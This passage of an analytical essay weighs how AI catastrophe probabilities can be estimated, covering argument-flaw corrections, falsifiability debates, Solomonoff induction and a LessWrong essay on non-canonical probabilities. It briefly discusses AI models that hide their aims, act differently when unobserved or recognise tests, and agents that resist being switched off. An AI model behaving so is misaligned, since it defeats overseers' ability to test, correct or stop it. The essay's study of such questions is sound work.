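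This happened because the designers had left a reaction out of their calculation, so more careful arithmetic would not have prevented it. Giving every uncertain number a range, the usual safeguard, would also have failed, because it protects only against errors in numbers that are already in the model. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could also have missed a reaction when they listed those that might spread through air, although their safety margin came mainly from how quickly hot air loses energy.

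Bravo's designers correctly predicted an enormous explosion from a type of bomb with a very short history, though they got its size wrong by a factor of about two and a half or three. The test therefore doesn't show that forecasts from theory are useless. But an error that large matters a great deal if the forecast is that a disaster will be narrowly avoided.

### When the argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, provide a way to take such mistakes into account. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they argue, it gives the chance that the catastrophe happens *if the report's argument is sound*. Call the catastrophe *X* and the soundness of the argument *A*. The probability that people actually care about is

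$$P(X) = P(A) \times P(X \mid A) + P(\text{not } A) \times P(X \mid \text{not } A)$$

The first term covers the case in which the argument is sound, and the second covers the case in which it is flawed. Ord and colleagues suppose that the report's argument has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. The second term is then one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

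The same sum works for the burning atmosphere. Clark had heard a figure of three in a million for the risk, though he could not remember where. Suppose a calculation did give that number, that there was a 1 in 100 chance that the physicists had missed something important, and that in that case the chance of ignition was 1 in 1,000. Then

$$P(X) = 0.99 \times 0.000003 + 0.01 \times 0.001 \approx 0.000013$$

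or about 13 in a million. More than three quarters of the risk comes from the possible mistake. Recalculating the three in a million to another decimal place would hardly help. Checking for missing reactions would.

Assuming a 1 in 100 chance of a serious mistake is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper got the scrutiny that papers in top journals get. Retractions catch only some of the serious errors. Hospital staff, who have good reason to be careful, get the dose wrong about 1 or 2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results had errors.

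Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that an argument is flawed by dividing it into its background theory, the model built from that theory, and the calculations. The argument is sound only if all three are good enough for the purpose. If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model a 99% chance given that the theory is, and the calculations a 99.9% chance of being correct, the argument has about a 98.8% chance of being sound. At Castle Bravo, nuclear theory could accommodate the missing reaction, but the designers' model of the bomb did not include it. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 for a more ordinary reason, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

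A second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the risk of error. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. But arguments are often less independent than they look. Two calculations that use the same list of reactions can both fail because the list omits one.

The correction raises tiny estimates, such as the sceptic's guess that there was less than a 0.001% chance of a single being dominating all others within ten years. If there is a 1% chance that the reasoning behind this guess is badly wrong, and a 1% chance of the event in that case, the probability rises to about 0.011%, eleven times the sceptic's figure. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely for theoretical reasons therefore has to be extremely sure of the theory before giving a number that low.

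Ord and colleagues point out that the correction also lowers very high estimates. Suppose an argument implies a 99% chance of doom, but there is a 30% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and doom is 10% likely if it does. The corrected estimate is about 72%. If the chance of a flaw is 50%, the estimate falls to about 55%. An estimate near the middle changes much less, unless doom is far more or far less likely when the argument fails.

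The hardest number to choose is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is unsound. A flaw in an argument for doom or for safety returns people to the probability they would have assigned without the argument, and doesn't establish the opposite conclusion. Two people with different priors can therefore agree completely about how reliable an argument is and still reach very different estimates.

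### Knowing the end but not the steps

Bravo's designers could use experiments to correct their mistakes, but forecasters of AI doom may not discover theirs until it is too late. Their critics therefore want predictions about what will happen before then. Matthew Barnett asked for such predictions in an online exchange with defenders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation Yudkowsky founded. He believed several people there put the chance of doom this century above 80% without a global pause in AI development, while his own figure was below 20%. He argued that a model of the world good enough to justify such confidence should also yield new predictions about the years before doom.

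Yudkowsky replies to this sort of demand that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps that lead to them. Barnett called this "a cop-out", because near events are usually easier to forecast than distant ones. Barnett's opponents offered counterexamples. Scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 better than the weather two months from now. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly have decayed within an hour. A chess player can't predict the moves of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, but can be sure of losing to it.

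The climate example compares an average with a single day's weather. Barnett answered that it should compare the climate of 2040 with the climate of 2100, and that 2040 is easier to predict. He agreed that the end state of a chemical reaction can be easier to predict than the intermediate stages, but said chemists have strong evidence that reactions settle into such a state. He had seen no comparable argument about AI, let alone one that the end state would be human extinction. He said the chess example assumes most of its conclusion. It assumes that humans and AIs are two united sides in a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, that the AI wants to win, and that winning means killing everyone.

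Barnett is right that the examples need outside support. People know that the atom will decay because physicists have measured its half-life, and they know that Stockfish will win because it has beaten strong players many times. But the examples do refute a general rule that anyone who can't predict the steps can't predict the outcome. A forecaster needs a reason to think that many different sequences of steps lead to the same outcome. Those who expect doom argue that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, so the details of the goal hardly matter. This theory about agents needs testing like any other.

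Theories that can't predict every step usually still predict some. One participant in the exchange noted that people who forecast millions of Covid infections within five months also had a forecast for the second month, although they could not have said how hard it would be to make a vaccine. Similarly, the Epistemologist can't name the year Bankman's fund will collapse, but her theory implies that it holds less money than it owes. An auditor could check this while every investor was still getting paid.

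A theory that a model is hiding its aims should have checkable consequences too, such as different behaviour when the model has good reason to think nobody is watching. These tests are harder to run on a model that recognises them, just as an audit is harder when a company forges its accounts. A clean result is then weaker evidence of safety, but it isn't evidence of scheming.

### Unfalsifiable compared with what?

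The Spokesperson also accuses the Epistemologist of holding an unfalsifiable theory, because he promises that the fund will pay in two years, whereas she says it might or might not. Yudkowsky has her answer with the example of a coin. If a coin is fair, someone who says it always lands heads has a 50% chance of being refuted on the next toss, while neither result can refute someone who says it is fair. This doesn't make it reasonable to assume that every coin in the street always lands heads.

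The reply is correct about a single toss, but a bold theory gains support when its predictions keep coming true. Ten heads in a row favour "always heads" over "fair" by 1,024 to 1. Similarly, if the Epistemologist gives the fund a 50% chance of surviving two more years, and an honest fund would be certain to pay, another round of payments should make her less suspicious. She can discount the payments only because she knows that honest funds are not that steady.

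In a separate discussion about MIRI, one commenter argued that falsifiability depends on which rival theory you compare a claim with. He used the cartoon of a dog sitting calmly in a burning room. Someone who says the fire will kill the dog makes many testable predictions that conflict with the view that the fire will go out, such as that the room will get hotter and brighter. But testing these predictions can't settle a disagreement with someone who agrees that the fire will grow but thinks the dog will somehow survive, because both people expect to see the same things until the end.

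He thought the AI dispute was similar. People worried about doom had made predictions that conflicted with the views of those who thought AGI impossible in their lifetimes, or who expected AI to remain a tool rather than become an agent. But they had made none that conflicted with the views of optimists, who also expected capable AI agents but thought things would turn out well. He said the optimists' theory was just as hard to test against the pessimists'.

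If two theories give the same probability to everything anyone will observe before the outcome, their likelihood ratio is 1, and those observations can't favor either theory. So a critic can't use the lack of tests to refute predictions of catastrophe while treating safety as established.

But the symmetry doesn't justify high confidence in doom either. Someone who starts at 10% stays at 10%. To reach 80% or 99%, a person needs a prior that was already high or observations that one theory predicts better than the other. Believers in doom also can't say that recent progress in AI has strengthened their theory against the optimists' while saying that the two theories predict the same progress. If the progress did favour doom, then less of it, or progress of a different kind, would have counted against doom, so the theory was testable.

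The commenter's main opponent replied that people should be suspicious of any theory of doom that predicts nothing unusual beforehand. If a prophet announced a supernatural catastrophe, people would want to see a miracle before giving away their possessions. There have been many such prophets, which is a fair reason for a low prior on the whole class of such claims. How far this applies to AI depends on whether the theory of AI catastrophe belongs in that class. Unlike a supernatural catastrophe, the fire in the cartoon works by a mechanism that everyone understands.

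The first commenter added that when theories agree about everything seen so far, people can still examine the premises and compare how simple the theories are. But Yudkowsky's Epistemologist warns that nobody can decide whether to trust Bankman by counting the assumptions in each theory or the bytes in a computer program. She thinks people have to ask which kinds of fund are common in their world.

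## What Solomonoff induction learns from past data

Solomonoff induction is a method of prediction that ranks theories by counting the bytes in a computer program. Yudkowsky's Epistemologist doesn't think anyone can judge Bankman's fund this way. Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, published the method in 1964, and its supporters consider it the ideal way to learn from experience. It matters to the dispute over AI because it relies entirely on past observations, as sceptics ask, and still gives a probability to futures that contain something new.

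### Theories as programs

Solomonoff induction takes as its input everything observed so far, written as a single string of 0s and 1s. The string can hold anything a computer can store. *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (Yudkowsky, 2021) uses the example of a robot's webcam, which produces about four billion bits per second.

A theory is a program that prints a string of this kind. The theory fits the data if its output begins with the observed string, and whatever it prints after that is its prediction. The programs run on a universal Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that can run any program.

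Infinitely many programs fit any set of data, so the method needs a way to weight them. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain the weights by imagining someone who writes programs by tossing a coin for each bit. The chance of producing one particular 8-bit program is 1/256, and every extra bit halves the chance. A program *p* of length ℓ(*p*) therefore gets a weight of 2 to the power of −ℓ(*p*), which favours simple theories. The predictor runs every program and deletes those whose output contradicts the observations. If *x* is the observed string, the total weight of the programs that remain is

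$$M(x) = \sum_{p:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The condition under the sum means that program *p*, running on machine *U*, prints a string that begins with *x*. (The sum leaves out programs that merely add useless bits to the end of a shorter one.) The probability that *y* comes next is the share of this weight that belongs to programs that go on to print *y*:

$$M(y \mid x) = \frac{M(xy)}{M(x)}$$

Suppose someone has observed 0101 and only three programs fit. A 5-bit program prints 01 forever, an 8-bit program prints 0101 and then only 1s, and a 10-bit program prints 0101 and then only 0s. Their weights are in the ratio 32 to 4 to 1. The 5-bit and 10-bit programs both continue with 0, so the probability of 0 is 33/37, or about 89%. If the next bit is 1, the data rule out both programs, even though one is the shortest, and the 8-bit program has all the weight.

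In Bayesian terms, the data has a probability of 1 under each program that fits it and 0 under every other program. The programs that fit therefore keep their original odds relative to each other, however much data comes in.

The predictor updates only on bits it has already received. Rathmanner and Hutter write that the data behind any induction "can be regarded as a history", which is close to the weak historical rule. But they point out that a future observation can reveal a past event. A crater that geologists find next year will be new data, even if the impact is ancient.

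Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities that the next symbol is 0 or 1 can add up to less than 1 unless someone rescales them. Some people have tried to interpret the missing probability as the chance that the world ends. The philosopher Sterkenburg (2026) objects in *Solomonoff Induction* that if the string can describe anything, it could also describe the end of the world. The example below follows his suggestion by treating a catastrophe as an entry in the record.

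### A catastrophe without precedent

Two programs could predict the yearly record of the first dam ever built. Program A prints "ordinary year" forever. Program B prints "ordinary year" until some year *T*, then "catastrophe" to record the dam bursting. Program B needs extra instructions for the change and its date. If these make it 7 bits longer, the odds of B against A are 1 to 128.

Both programs predict every ordinary year before *T* with certainty, so each of those years has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 128. If these were the only two programs, the probability of a burst in year *T* would be 1/129, or about 0.8%, both when the dam opened and just before year *T*.

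Years without a burst do count against programs that predicted one in those years. Suppose there are 64 versions of program B, each predicting that the dam will burst in a different one of the next 64 years, and each 7 bits longer than A. Together they have half the weight of A, so the chance of a burst within 64 years is one in three. After 32 years without a burst, half of the versions are ruled out, and the chance of a burst in the remaining 32 years is 20%. But the chance of a burst in the next year has risen slightly, from about 0.5% to 0.6%, because ruling out some programs raises the probability of each one that remains.

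In the full method, some dates take more bits to write than others. Rathmanner and Hutter show that after *n* ordinary entries, the chance that the next one is different is roughly 2 to the power of −*K*(*n*), where *K*(*n*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *n*. Strangely, this makes a change more likely after 1,000,000 entries than after 982,093, because the round number has a shorter program. Both chances are tiny, and the sum over all *n* is finite, so the method can become almost certain that a pattern will never break. Laplace's rule doesn't allow this, because it implies that any pattern that could break eventually will.

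So far the catastrophe has been an arbitrary addition to program B. Now suppose the record also contains measurements of the water seeping out at the foot of the dam. Program B includes a law of erosion that reproduces these measurements and also implies that the dam will burst in year *T*. Program A has no such law and has to encode the measurements less compactly. If the law saves 10 bits, program B goes from 7 bits longer than A to 3 bits shorter. Although no dam has ever burst, the odds become 8 to 1 in favour of the catastrophe, a probability of about 89%.

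Program C uses the same law of erosion as B to describe the seepage but adds an exception that keeps the dam standing in year *T*. If the exception makes C 7 bits longer than B, C has only 1/128 of B's weight, and the probability of a burst hardly changes. But there may be a natural reason for an exception, such as engineers who repair the dam whenever the seepage gets bad. If describing the repairs makes C only one bit longer than B, C has half of B's weight, and the probability of a burst falls to 8/13, or about 62%.

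Much of the disagreement about AI is over something like the length of this exception. People who agreed on a theory that explained how today's models behave could still disagree about whether it needs an extra assumption to predict a catastrophe or to predict that there won't be one.

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a newcomer to Solomonoff induction asks how it would estimate the chance that Canada will invade the United States, and suggests starting with a year-by-year record with no invasions except around 1812. The method's defender replies that this would leave out almost everything relevant. The predictor should receive everything the newcomer has ever seen or heard, because any of it might help, perhaps even a Canadian warplane that once passed through the newcomer's field of view unnoticed.

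Solomonoff induction therefore obeys the weak historical rule and breaks the strong one. That alone doesn't refute the strong rule, since Solomonoff may simply have chosen a different one, but the strong rule also fails in very simple cases. Someone who has watched a counter go from 1 to 500 has never seen it show 501. If only past appearances of 501 were evidence, they would have no reason to expect 501 next, and they would have the same problem at 502. Solomonoff induction learns the pattern after a few numbers.

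The person could reply that 501 is a familiar kind of event, a number one larger than the last. But deciding which events are of the same kind requires a theory, as it did with the reference classes for AI, and under a theory of erosion, the burst dam is the same kind of event as the seepage before it. The strong rule then excludes very little. It is false as a general principle about evidence, although the example doesn't show that anyone has a theory of AI as good as the law of erosion.

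### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Supporters of Solomonoff induction trust it largely because of a theorem that Solomonoff published in 1978. Let μ be the process that really generates the data. It may involve chance, but a computer must be able to calculate its probabilities. Let *K*(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that does so. If the predictions are rescaled so that they add up to 1, then

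$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\big(M(1 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1 \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

At each step *t*, the formula takes the difference between the predicted and the true probability that the next bit is 1, given all the earlier bits, and squares it. It then averages over the ways the data could have turned out and adds up the results for all steps. The total is never more than about 0.35 times *K*(μ). (Rathmanner and Hutter give a bound twice as large, because they count the errors for both 0 and 1, and they add a constant that doesn't depend on the amount of data.)

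If the true process takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total error is at most about 347, even over an infinite future, so the errors must shrink towards zero. The only assumption about the process is that a computer could simulate it.

The guarantee is most impressive when there are many predictions. Yudkowsky compares the predictor with a newborn baby whose inherited brain wiring amounts to a 75-megabyte program. The predictor's total surprise can exceed the baby's by at most 75 megabytes. A webcam produces more than six times that much data in a second, so after that second the predictor should predict most of the picture about as well as the baby.

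But a limit on the total error doesn't guarantee a small error at any particular step. Suppose the true process is the original program B, with an arbitrary date and no law of erosion. In year *T* the predictor gives the catastrophe a probability of 1/129, so its squared error is about 0.98. The 7 extra bits in program B raise the limit on the total error by about 2.4. The predictor can therefore be almost perfect in every ordinary year, almost completely wrong in the year of the catastrophe, and still stay within the limit.

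An error like this hardly matters when predicting pixels, because billions of good predictions follow. After human extinction, nobody would be left to benefit from the later predictions. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the method would give doom a high probability in time if doom were coming, or a low one if it were not.

Rathmanner and Hutter also give a bound on future errors after the first *n* observations. Apart from a small term for *n* itself, the bound depends on how many bits it takes to describe the true process given the past data. In their example, a complicated picture about a million bits long appears again and again. The bound is huge before the picture first appears but very small after one appearance, because a short program can then copy the picture.

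If the past measurements at the dam reveal the law of erosion, they likewise leave the predictor little more to learn, and it should make few errors from then on. If the catastrophe is an arbitrary change in year *T*, the past contains no trace of it, and the predictor still has to learn the bits that specify the change. So even an ideal predictor can learn about an unprecedented event only to the extent that the past has something in common with it.

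### The choice of computer

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, just as the length of a text depends on the language. For any string, there is a universal machine that prints it from a one-bit program. The weight that Solomonoff induction gives a theory therefore depends on the choice of machine.

The choice of machine is usually thought to matter little, because one machine can imitate another using a compiler, a program that translates between them. Changing machines therefore lengthens any program by at most the length of the compiler. *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction* (2012), a tutorial for beginners, concludes that the choice is "generally agreed not to be a concern", because a fixed difference matters less as data accumulate.

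This is too optimistic for a forecast like the one about the dam. The seepage measurements turned odds of 1 to 128 into 8 to 1 by saving 10 bits. A machine whose built-in instructions happened to favor program B over program A by 10 bits would produce the same odds with no measurements. Ten bits is little more than one typed character. Ordinary years before *T* would never correct the difference, because both programs predict those years equally well. Canceling it would take observations that favor program A by a combined likelihood ratio of about 1,000.

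Sterkenburg points out that two machines can assign the same string probabilities that differ by any factor. If a computable process generates the data, both machines' predictions will almost certainly converge to the true probabilities eventually. But nobody can say in advance how long this will take, and people forecasting AI catastrophe can't wait for that convergence.

Rathmanner and Hutter regard the problem as a "philosophical nuisance" that arises only with strangely designed machines. They suggest restricting the choice to natural machines, roughly those with short compilers between them. They admit that this requires an agreed starting machine, that none exists, and that choosing the most natural machine as the starting point would be circular. The restriction excludes a machine built to produce one particular forecast, but it still allows differences of 10 bits between machines,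 since a compiler of even a few hundred bits would count as very short.

Yudkowsky defends Solomonoff induction by showing how hard it is to rig the choice of machine. Suppose someone insists that every bit has a 99% chance of being 1, and picks a machine that encodes this theory in one bit but needs 200 bits for a sensible rival. If about half the observed bits are 1s, the theory's probability relative to the rival falls by a factor of roughly 25 with every two bits, and the rival becomes more probable within about a hundred bits. To delay this for longer, the person would need a machine with an enormous bias built into it, which anyone who looked at the machine could see.

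He is right about theories that make different predictions at every step. But programs A and B make the same predictions until year *T*, and a bias far too small to look like cheating can decide between them.

No computer can run the method, because it has to check every program, and no general procedure can tell whether a program that has printed nothing for a long time will ever print more. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed with a simple argument that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a string by always choosing the next bit that the predictor considers less likely, or either bit if they are equally likely. A computer can follow this recipe, so the string has a computable pattern. But the predictor never gives the correct next bit more than a 50% chance, so it never learns the pattern.

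Supporters usually answer that people can use computable approximations, for example by limiting how long each program may run. Sterkenburg cites a dilemma raised by Neth, another philosopher. Supporters can't give this answer and also defend the arbitrary choice of machine by saying that all the machines agree in the long run, because that agreement holds for the uncomputable predictions, not necessarily for approximations. Every computable approximation misses some patterns, and different approximations can miss different ones, so two of them may go on disagreeing however much data they receive.

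A supporter can avoid this problem by giving up one of the replies, either treating the uncomputable method purely as an ideal or choosing one approximation and defending its assumptions. Only the second option can produce an actual probability of doom, and it again raises the question of why other people should accept those assumptions.

Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff induction provides much guidance even for choosing an approximation. Any computable method counts as an approximation for some choice of machine, so the advice to approximate Solomonoff induction rules out no computable method. He also argues that Solomonoff induction is reliable because it gives every theory in its class some weight, and that the proof doesn't depend on the preference for short programs. Other weights would also give a convergence theorem, with a different limit on the total error. So the theorem is no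 reason to prefer odds of 1 to 128 for the dam over odds of 1 to 10. He concludes that every usable method makes restrictive assumptions, and that people should examine those assumptions instead of hoping for a universal method.

This seems right about the numbers in a forecast, but it doesn't affect the case against the strong historical rule, which needs only two or three programs and some easily checked arithmetic. On almost any machine, a law that shortens the description of enough past observations will make up for the extra length of an unprecedented prediction, though the number of observations needed depends on the machine.

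### What an ideal can prove about forecasters

Solomonoff hoped that his method could serve as a "gold standard" for other methods. Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to perfect chess, which would require searching every possible game. Yudkowsky recounts how Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how an unlimited computer could play perfectly. No computer beat the world champion until 1997, but Shannon had understood the problem in a way Poe had not.

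A commenter on the dialogue objected that Shannon's method needs only finite computation, and that a cut-down version could already play tolerable chess. Solomonoff induction needs infinite computation, the commenter said, and cut-down versions are either useless or too demanding to run even on a computer the size of the observable universe. The commenter preferred a more modest lesson, that if two theories explain the same observations and people can tell which would make the shorter program, they should favour that one, other things being equal.

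Even this modest lesson is hard to apply to AI, because nobody has written the competing theories as programs, and a theory's length in English is a poor guide to its length as a program. Yudkowsky points out that a child can easily understand that God put the rainbow in the sky as a sign, while diffraction takes much longer to explain. But a program for diffraction needs only a few equations, while a program for God would have to describe a mind. "AI will turn out like earlier technologies" and "a capable agent will resist being switched off" are both short sentences, but we can't tell from their length how many bits it would take to write either theory as a program.

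An ideal predictor also considers every computable theory, whereas human forecasters consider only the few they have thought of. Solomonoff's theorem offers them no protection if they leave out the right one, as Castle Bravo's designers did.

Human limits may even justify ignoring some evidence. The newcomer in Yudkowsky's dialogue asks whether a person could do better by forgetting part of the data. The defender answers that this makes sense for someone with limited computing power, but that a reasoner without such limits never expects to do worse by taking in another observation. A sceptic could therefore accept everything above and still recommend the strong historical rule as a habit for people, who are easily persuaded by a good story. The habit is a good one if forecasters who use only past cases of the same kind make fewer serious mistakes than those who also use theories. Whether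 they do depends on how well people reason with theories, and researchers would have to test that by comparing forecasts with what later happened.

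## The case that past data cannot settle the question

Some people accept that evidence consists of past observations and that a theory can predict something new, but still doubt that anyone can learn the probability of AI catastrophe. They think past observations fit theories that predict catastrophe about as well as theories that don't. If so, a person's estimate depends almost entirely on their prior. This would explain why people who know the same facts give such different estimates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites a survey of AI researchers whose estimates ranged from 0% to 100%.

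*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a February 2026 essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, develops this position in the most detail. The essay is not peer-reviewed, and its author says that most of the mathematics comes from other people's work. The author calls a probability "canonical" if every reasonable scientific framework gives roughly the same number on the available evidence. The risk from a large asteroid is canonical because astronomers' repeated measurements of orbits move different starting estimates towards the same narrow range. The author argues that p(doom) isn't canonical, even for an ideal reasoner who uses Solomonoff induction and has unlimited computing power.

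### Evidence that fits both theories

Suppose one person puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% and another puts it at 80%. They watch AI for ten years and agree that each year's events were 1.02 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Over the decade, this compounds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, so the first person moves to 12% and the second to 83%. If the decade's events had instead been 1,000 times as likely if catastrophe isn't coming, their estimates would have fallen to about 0.01% and 0.4%, and they would disagree much less.

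The author thinks AI is like the first case and calls this "evidential screening". Another year without a catastrophe fits the theory that everyone dies later just as well as the theory that nobody does. According to the essay, the two sides would still disagree after a thousand safe years.

That is true only if the theories of doom put the danger more than a thousand years away. If a theory gives doom a 1% chance each year, the probability of a thousand safe years is about 1 in 23,000, so that many safe years would be strong evidence against the theory. The claim works better for the next few years, since many theories of doom don't predict a catastrophe until AI is much more powerful.

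### How far apart the priors can be

On this view, a person's worldview is like the programming language in Solomonoff induction, because both make some explanations easy to express and others long and awkward.

The main example is a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Bostrom compared building AGI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die anyway if nothing changes. Yudkowsky answered with a parable in which AGI is an approaching asteroid and people who talk like Bostrom sound like a cult. The author imagines that doom through misaligned AI takes few bits to write in Yudkowsky's language, while a future in which institutions keep AI safe takes few bits in Bostrom's.

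An obvious objection is that a good reasoner averages over many theories, including moderate ones, so the choice of language shouldn't matter much. The author replies that a change of language can lengthen or shorten a whole group of theories at once. Suppose one group of theories gives doom a 90% chance and the other gives it 2%. If *w* is the weight of the high-risk group, then

$$P(\text{doom}) = 0.9\,w + 0.02\,(1 - w)$$

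If a language makes the high-risk group 5 bits shorter, the odds are 32 to 1 in its favour and the probability of doom is about 87%. If the language makes it 5 bits longer, the odds are 1 to 32 and the probability is about 5%. This difference remains as long as the data fit both groups equally well.

The length of the compilers that translate between the languages limits how large this difference can get. If the compiler for each direction is 5 bits long, the odds between two theories can differ by at most 10 bits, or a factor of 1,024, which is the difference in this example. The author uses this limit to argue that people are not free to choose whatever p(doom) they like.

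The limit doesn't restrict two people's odds much, because real compilers are far longer than 5 bits. With 200 bits in each direction, the odds could differ by a factor of about 10 to the power of 120, so one person could be practically certain of doom and the other practically certain of safety.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) is more optimistic about this drawback. It discusses "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented, roughly for things that are green until some date and blue afterwards. Someone whose language treats "grue" as a basic word might expect emeralds to turn blue. The paper predicts that the choice of basic words will matter less as learning problems grow more complicated, but as with the dam, that helps little if the observations that would distinguish the theories come only at the end.

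The essay's theorem about the gap between estimates assumes that the likelihood ratio between the two groups of theories stays near 1, and shows how far apart the estimates can then remain. It doesn't show that data about AI meet this assumption, and the author doesn't test it on any. The main example doesn't support the assumption either. As the author notes, Bostrom takes p(doom) as an input and considers values from 1% to 99%, so he and Yudkowsky mostly disagree about how to decide under a given risk.

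### News that moves people in opposite directions

The author also argues that when observations do matter, they may increase disagreement. Suppose a company releases a model that finds many zero-day exploits, ways to attack software through flaws its makers don't know about. One camp raises its estimate of the risk because it concludes that AI is advancing faster than people can control it, while the other lowers its estimate because it expects the news to alarm governments into regulating AI in time.

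If the first camp thinks the news is twice as likely in worlds that end in doom, its estimate of doom rises from 80% to 89%. If the second thinks the news is half as likely in those worlds, its estimate falls from 10% to about 5%. Both have updated correctly, given their own assumptions.

The author models a long series of such events as a random walk. Suppose the camps start 10 bits apart and each observation widens or narrows the gap by one bit. If 30% of observations widen the gap, the camps need 25 observations on average to agree. If 45% widen it, they need 100, and if 55% do, they have only a 13% chance of ever agreeing.

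This argument conflicts with the limit that translation places on disagreement. If two ideal reasoners' languages can be translated into each other, their disagreement can never exceed a fixed amount set by the length of the translation, whatever they observe, because any fully specified theory gives the data the same probability in both languages. The gap can keep growing only if each camp gives the other's theories zero weight. The essay mentions this case in a footnote, but its ideal reasoner uses Solomonoff induction, which gives every computable theory some weight, so the case can't arise.

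It can happen to people, who often ignore theories they find implausible. But people can also check why they updated in opposite directions. In the exploit example, the second camp expects governments to act, so it has to explain why if they do nothing for several years. If governments act quickly and effectively, the first camp has to explain why.

### Defining a permanent loss

People who agree about the evidence could still be estimating the probability of different events. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that human extinction is a useful concept but leaves out other outcomes that would be similarly bad. Many writers therefore define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

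*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that no finite test can recognise a permanent loss. To estimate the probability of such a loss by simulation, someone would run many possible futures on a computer and count those that end in doom. The counting program has to stop at some point and answer yes or no. If it stops after 10,000 years without a recovery, it will misclassify a future in which humanity recovers in year 10,001, and any later cutoff has the same problem.

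The author then proves that a program can only reduce these errors by becoming longer, and that no computer can calculate the information needed to get all the simple futures right. People would have to choose between a simple definition that misclassifies some futures and a complicated one that depends on their own worldview.

The mathematics is less damaging than this suggests. The proof sets a minimum for the error, but each extra bit in the program can halve that minimum, so 50 extra bits could make it about a million billion times smaller. The real error could be much larger, but the proof gives no reason to think it would noticeably change anyone's p(doom).

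Forecasters already use finite definitions. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse that begins before 2100 and keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A collapse that lasted 999,999 years wouldn't count, but hardly anyone's estimate depends on that. Vague definitions still cause trouble, since one forecaster may count a world run by AIs in which people live comfortably as a catastrophe and another may not. Forecasters can fix this by specifying which outcomes they include.

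### A meteor and a missing mechanism

In a comment on the essay, one reader imagined an Earth-sized planet that no meteor had ever hit. Its inhabitants see a meteor the size of the Moon heading straight for them. The reader thought it would be crazy for them to call the probability of extinction unknowable, because they know enough physics and geology to work out what will happen.

The author agreed. The collision would be unprecedented, but the inhabitants have seen gravity and motion at work in other objects and agree on the mechanism. With AI, the author said, people disagree about the mechanism.

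So a lack of past cases isn't what makes a probability non-canonical, although the essay's title suggests it is. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments of people who speak about AI risk, attributes to two speakers the view that a valid probability requires both past cases and known mechanisms. The meteor example shows that a known mechanism can be enough without past cases.

The reader also argued that ordinary knowledge is a good basis for choosing between theories of AI. People who argue about doom use models of algorithms, economics and politics, and their opponents challenge those models with other facts. An ideal reasoner with enough patience could settle the dispute, perhaps by simulating a million civilisations atom by atom as they built superintelligence.

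The author answered that data, however plentiful, must discriminate between the competing theories. If a theory of doom through deceptive AI and a theory of safety through good institutions predict exactly the same present, the likelihood ratio between them is 1. Unlimited computing power can't supply the missing data. Even with a perfect simulation, someone would have to decide whether a particular arrangement of atoms counted as doom.

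The point about the ratio is correct, but it applies to the meteor too. Suppose a theory keeps ordinary physics but adds one exception, that the meteor will stop a mile above the ground. This theory fits every past observation as well as ordinary physics does. The inhabitants still expect to die, because the exception is arbitrary. With AI, reasonable people disagree about which theory contains the arbitrary exception.

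But each side's theory of AI is made up of smaller claims, such as claims about how far training can control a model's aims or how quickly governments respond to accidents. Evidence can show that one of these claims is false, and anyone who relied on it then needs a new assumption to reach the same conclusion. The reader is right that ordinary knowledge can help decide between the theories in this way, but didn't show that we already have enough of it to settle the question.

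The simulation is a harder problem for the essay's argument than the reply suggests. Computers and governments consist of atoms that obey the same physics as meteors. A reasoner who knew the physics and much of the present state of the world, and had unlimited computing power, would seem to have an agreed mechanism for AI as well. People can't run such a simulation, so they have to use theories about agents and institutions, and those theories are in dispute. The essay's conclusion is therefore more convincing for human forecasters than for the ideal reasoner the essay describes.

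### What a model would need to test the argument

Researchers could still try to test an argument for doom in a model much simpler than a simulation of the world. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, investigate what such a model would have to contain. They take no position on whether AI will cause extinction. They want theoretical methods because a direct experiment could kill everyone, and even indirect experiments usually require building powerful AI.

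They hypothesize that an AI pursuing almost any goal to the extreme would cause human extinction. They name the hypothesis after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

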